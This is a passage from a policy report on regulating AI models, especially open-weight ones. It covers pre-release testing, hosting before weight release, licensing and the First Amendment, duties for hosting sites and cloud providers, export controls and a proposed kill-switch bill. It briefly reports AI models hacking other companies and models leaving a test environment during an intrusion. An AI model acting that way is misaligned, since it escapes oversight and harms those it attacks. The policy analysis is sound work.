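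### Matching the options to the gaps

| Option | Updates to hosted models | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for each version | Lists every new version; officials can check with outside tests | Lists internal versions, if the developer files honestly |
| Change-control plan | Limits how far a model can change without review | Helps only if the plan covers internal versions |
| Notice at a threshold | Helps little with small updates | Reveals that a powerful model exists |
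| Review before staff use | No | Gives the date when use begins and the company's safety argument |
| Audits and licensed verifiers | Check how the company handles updates | Check its safeguards, but only at larger companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Can examine updates that the company called minor | Offer the fullest view, if they can report to officials |
| Whistleblower protection | Occasional reports | Occasional reports, including on what filings leave out |
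| Sharing between states | Adds little | Lets states compare the summaries they receive |

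## Options for open-weight models

Version entries, audits and embedded evaluators all work best when the developer still controls the model. Once Heron's weights are public, a regulator has to work through whoever handles the copies, such as the website that hosts the files, the cloud company that rents out chips to run them, or a bank that builds a product on them. The regulator has the most power before publication, when it can still stop the release, but a rule blocking release also faces the strongest legal objections.

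### Testing before publication

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed banning open-weight models and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testers would look for hacking ability, help with biological attacks and signs of misalignment. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

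Testers would need to test an open-weight model more aggressively than a hosted one, by fine-tuning it as well as removing its safeguards. Suppose a model called Heron solves 24 of 200 hacking tasks as its developer set it up, and 70 after testers fine-tune it for a day. The decision about publishing its weights should be based on the second figure.

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss this. They propose a tiered system in which developers may open a model only to the degree they have shown to be safe. There is currently no common standard, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

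A regulator would also have to decide what to compare Heron with. Publishing Heron adds little danger if ten public models already solve 70 of the tasks, but a lot if none solves more than 30. But a regulator that always compared new models with the best public one could approve a long series of small increases in danger that add up to a large one, much like the hospital alarm whose six updates each looked harmless.

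MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews would need to be backed by a ban on dangerous models that fail them. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China to take part. Both think limited cooperation is possible. MacCarthy would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market.

### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

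A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. If somebody finds a serious problem in between, the developer can still fix it or cancel publication.

Moonshot twice launched a model in 2026 before publishing its weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and the United States' CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability, apparently before the weights were out (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*).

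Eleven or twelve days is a short time to test a general model, and Moonshot was free to ignore the results. A law could set a minimum waiting period of 60 days and let the regulator extend it if testers found something serious. Most large developers could bear the delay, since they can charge for the hosted version. A university that can't afford to host its model could give the weights directly to the testers. Testing during the waiting period would not catch an ability that users discover a year later.

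Developers can also choose options between a hosted service and a public download. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" AI a dangerous oversimplification. A developer might, for instance, give the weights only to approved hospitals and universities, though the weights could then leak. In 2023 Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

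### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers apply output filters and account bans on their own servers, so a downloaded copy of a model comes without them. The copy does keep the effects of changes to the model's training. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links this decision to growing fears of AI-assisted hacking.

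Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

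The safeguard cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but did not make it safe. The released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, and anyone who wanted a better hacking tool could use DeepSeek's model instead.

The cuts should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user has to teach the model something instead of getting it to use what it already knows. The scores don't show how much harder. A regulator could ask the developer to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%. The cuts offer little protection if it takes three hours on one chip, but few criminals could afford three months on a thousand chips.

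Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusual for a model launch because it openly explains how the company reduced this ability. A law could require every developer of a powerful open-weight model to provide the same comparison. This would be expensive if it meant training a second version, so a regulator might require it only for the most capable models.

### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

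Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need the government's permission to publish weights. In the United States, this could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a "prior restraint", a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken, and courts are especially suspicious of such restrictions.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that weights are almost never human expression. Nobody writes them or can read them, so they don't carry a message from one person to another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which programmers also use to explain ideas to each other.

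Another essay on the legal website Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a strong claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive means.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) predicts that most current AI proposals would fail that test. But its examples include bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model may say. A limit on a model's ability to break into computers is easier to defend as a rule about what the model does.

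The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged American export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that a district court treated the program as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Model weights look more like object code. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding, so both sides can still cite it.

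Salib and colleagues expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny even if weights have some expressive content. Under that test, the government would need an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that restricted no more speech than necessary. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. An office that rejected every application without reading it would probably lose in court.

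*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, and to block a film it had to go to court and prove that the law allowed the block.

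A scheme for weights could work the same way. Suppose an agency has 30 days to test Heron against published limits. If it does nothing, the developer may publish the weights. To block publication after that, the agency has to prove to a judge that Heron exceeds a limit, and the judge has to decide promptly. The deadline prevents endless delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time.

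Mark and Scher think a scheme with such safeguards would probably survive. However, Congress would have to create it, because the Supreme Court requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides questions of great economic or political importance. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after several of the Court's rulings. The existing voluntary review could hardly serve as a model for a licence while its framework remains unpublished, as Conner (2026) noted in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

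### Duties for model-sharing websites

Rules for Hugging Face alone would affect a large share of open-weight downloads. The company could keep better records of where models come from, check its users' identities, and remove dangerous files.

Records of descent are the easiest of these to justify. Hugging Face could fill in missing parent tags by comparing models' weights. Suppose researchers discover that the original Heron model often gives the wrong dose for a common medicine. With complete records, Hugging Face could send a warning that day to the uploader of every Heron derivative it hosts. At the moment, it could warn only those who had declared that they used Heron.

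An identity check on people who upload powerful models would give officials somebody to contact. Checking everyone who downloads one would be much more intrusive. It would also have the same weakness as Meta's list of approved researchers, because it would identify the people who downloaded the model but not anyone they passed it to. Officials could limit checks to models above a capability threshold, so that a student could still download a small translation model without one.

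Removal works best on users who have something to lose by breaking a ban. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could apply to Hugging Face and to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He accepts that banned models would still circulate, as illegal guns do, but expects ordinary companies to avoid them. This is convincing for a bank but less so for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Regulators would also find it harder to see any use that continued underground.

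An order to remove a model's weights may also come too late. Forkast points out that people can copy Kimi K3's weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes, to other websites or run them on machines with no internet connection. Over a one-gigabit connection, the weights take about three hours to download, while a compressed 70-billion-parameter model takes less than five minutes. If a regulator ordered the files removed two days after publication, anyone who wanted a copy could already have one. Websites in other countries might keep hosting the files, and MacCarthy acknowledges that American law can't easily reach them.

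### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies know who pays to use their chips. A law could require them to verify customers' identities and report very large training runs. The US Department of Commerce proposed both requirements for foreign customers in January 2024. Regulators could use such reports to find developers that had never registered.

If cloud companies had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the reports would miss most changes to open-weight models. The one-day fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would be more than two million times too small to be reported. It would cost about $72, at $3 an hour for one chip.

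Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the job would produce too many reports. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could be running 100,000 such jobs a day, and most would have nothing to do with dangerous models. It usually can't tell which ones do, because it doesn't inspect what customers compute. Most customers would object if it did, especially hospitals and banks.

Some users don't need a cloud company to fine-tune a model, and if they use their own computer, other companies are unlikely to notice. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same fine-tune takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A gaming computer whose graphics card sustains 50 trillion operations a second would finish it in about 27 hours.

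Customer checks are more useful for the largest models, which most users have to run on rented hardware. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With these checks, investigators who traced a cyberattack to a rented server could ask for the customer's verified name, though a criminal might have used someone else's.

### Where export controls can work

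Export controls can stop a product at a border only if someone still controls it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because after publishing a model's weights, developers lose control of them.

Hosted models are easier to control than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it quickly switched the models off for all its customers, including Americans. A similar order could not have switched off downloaded copies of Kimi K3. According to the Harvard Law Review, lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

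The United States has also tried to control weights directly. A January 2025 rule covered some closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP but excluded open-weight ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open-source development outside the controls. But the exclusion had a practical reason. Once a file is on a public website, people abroad can download it, and there is no exporter to apply for a licence. Controlling the file's publication would raise the same First Amendment questions as the controls on Bernstein's encryption program. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

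Chip controls apply before anyone trains the model. Amodei supports them because he thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. However, the controls may have failed to stop one Chinese developer. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of copying an Anthropic model through distillation to develop Kimi K3 (OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026)).

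An article on the website Just Security cites Chinese progress in open-weight AI as evidence that denying access has reached its limits. Supporters of chip controls can answer that Chinese models would be even better without them, but this is hard to test. The controls may delay new models, but they don't help a regulator find copies of models already released.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

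An order under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) wouldn't stop downloaded copies because of how the bill defines the systems and companies it covers. The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. A company is covered only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

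The table applies this to Heron, assuming that its developer earns at least $500 million a year from the model.

| Who runs Heron | Offers it to others as a service? | Earns $500 million from it? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large cloud company that hosts a copy | Yes | Perhaps | Only if it earns enough |
| The firm in Lyon | Yes, if its marking tool runs online | No | No |
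| A hospital that uses a copy internally | No | No | No |
| A fraudster with a copy on a rented server | No | No | No |

After an order, the developer could stop running Heron on its own servers, though the fraudster's copy would keep working. The developer would also have to notify users "to the extent practicable", but it doesn't know who downloaded the weights.

The Secretary could change these definitions by rule, and would have to consider how developers make weights available. A broader definition could bring more companies under the law, but Heron's developer would still have no way to switch off a computer in someone else's office. If the rule required a developer to be able to stop every copy, no covered company could comply after publishing its weights. The Act would then effectively ban those companies from publishing weights, even though Congress had not clearly decided to do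 so.

The bill's sponsors had closed-weight models in mind. In August, Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because these models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI might have cited that exclusion after the Hugging Face intrusion, and officials could have replied that the models had left the test environment.

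The bill does not appear to have passed by early December, and it would lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Ofonagoro notes in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that businesses may worry about a government order suddenly switching off a system they rely on. Some might keep a downloaded model as a backup, so a kill switch for hosted models could slightly increase the use of models without one.

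### Records kept by hospitals, banks and employers

A regulator that can't trace copies of a model from its developer could instead require organisations to record which models they run. Registration in the EU's database doesn't require this. Lawyers already have reasons to want such records. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal technology professionals, describes a model's origin as a growing issue in due diligence and in the exchange of evidence before trials.

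A bank's record for a loan-scoring tool built on Heron might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original model | Heron, published weights |
| Source and date | Hugging Face, 14 March 2029 |
| Code calculated from the files | 5d82 |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on the bank's past loans, May 2029 |
| Used for | Scoring applications for personal loans |
| Responsible person | Head of credit risk |

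If researchers later found that Heron treated applicants from certain postcodes unfairly, the banking regulator could ask every bank to search its records and reply within a day or two. Without records, each bank would first have to find out whether its software used Heron, and some would have to ask a vendor. The records contain no customer data and can stay at the bank until an inspector asks for them.

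The duty would work best in organisations that inspectors already visit. Banks and hospitals keep many records for their regulators, and one more page per AI tool would add little work. Public bodies could start with their purchasing systems, for example by refusing to pay for an AI tool that has no record. This might prevent gaps like those in the Dutch register.

A record requirement would be harder to apply to small employers. A shop with eight employees is unlikely to calculate a code from a set of files, and New York City's experience suggests that many employers would publish nothing, without inspectors knowing why. Lawmakers could require small firms to record only the model's name and purpose, and only if they use AI to decide whom to hire or dismiss. Vendors could supply the rest. Some firms, and anyone using a model for fraud, still wouldn't comply.

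### What restrictions would cost

NTIA found that open-weight models let organisations with fewer resources take part in AI research, and that they spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, adds that they remain important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. It also has more control over updates than the customer of a hosted service, because nobody else can replace the model.

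More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in the summer of 2026, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*. The post argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data instead of depending on a few vendors. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

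Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and would benefit from stricter rules for open ones, and critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn that those rules could keep competitors out (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Many companies that oppose restrictions save money by using open models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, complains that the dispute is now more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what it can do. Applying the same rule to open and closed models, based on their measured abilities, would partly address this complaint.

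Restrictions in one country could also push users towards models from another. If American developers had to wait six months to publish and Chinese ones didn't, a start-up in Texas would probably use a Chinese model, and American officials would know less about how its developer had trained and tested it. Banning Chinese models would be a harsh response, and nearly 200 American start-ups have warned that it could raise costs and reduce competition, Ofonagoro reports. Amodei also thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people most likely to misuse a model aren't legitimate businesses.

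These drawbacks apply mainly to broad restrictions. A family tree of models on Hugging Face or a one-page record at a bank would hardly affect research or competition. Requiring a licence to publish a model could affect both, which is a good reason to limit the requirement to the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

### Preparing for misuse that nobody sees

Some copies will stay hidden under any of these rules. Özcan and colleagues therefore want governments to invest in society's preparedness as well as in safeguards, and Mishcon de Reya argues that institutions have to adapt to powerful AI tools being widely available. In practice, this means assuming that attackers have the best public model, even if no one has seen them use it.

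Defenders can take some measures without knowing which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. Installing software updates faster is an obvious first step, because open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack. If an attacker needs one day to do this and a hospital takes 30 days to install updates, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. Installing them in three days would reduce that to two. A bank can confirm large transfers by calling the customer on a known number, however convincing the emailed request is. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus.

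The lag between closed and open models also gives officials some time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

A few months is long enough to start installing software updates faster, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Relying on preparation also means that possible victims pay for protection instead of the developer, and a small clinic has much less money for security than the company that published the model. So far nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety. For biological weapons, testing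 a model before it is published may be the last chance to act in time.
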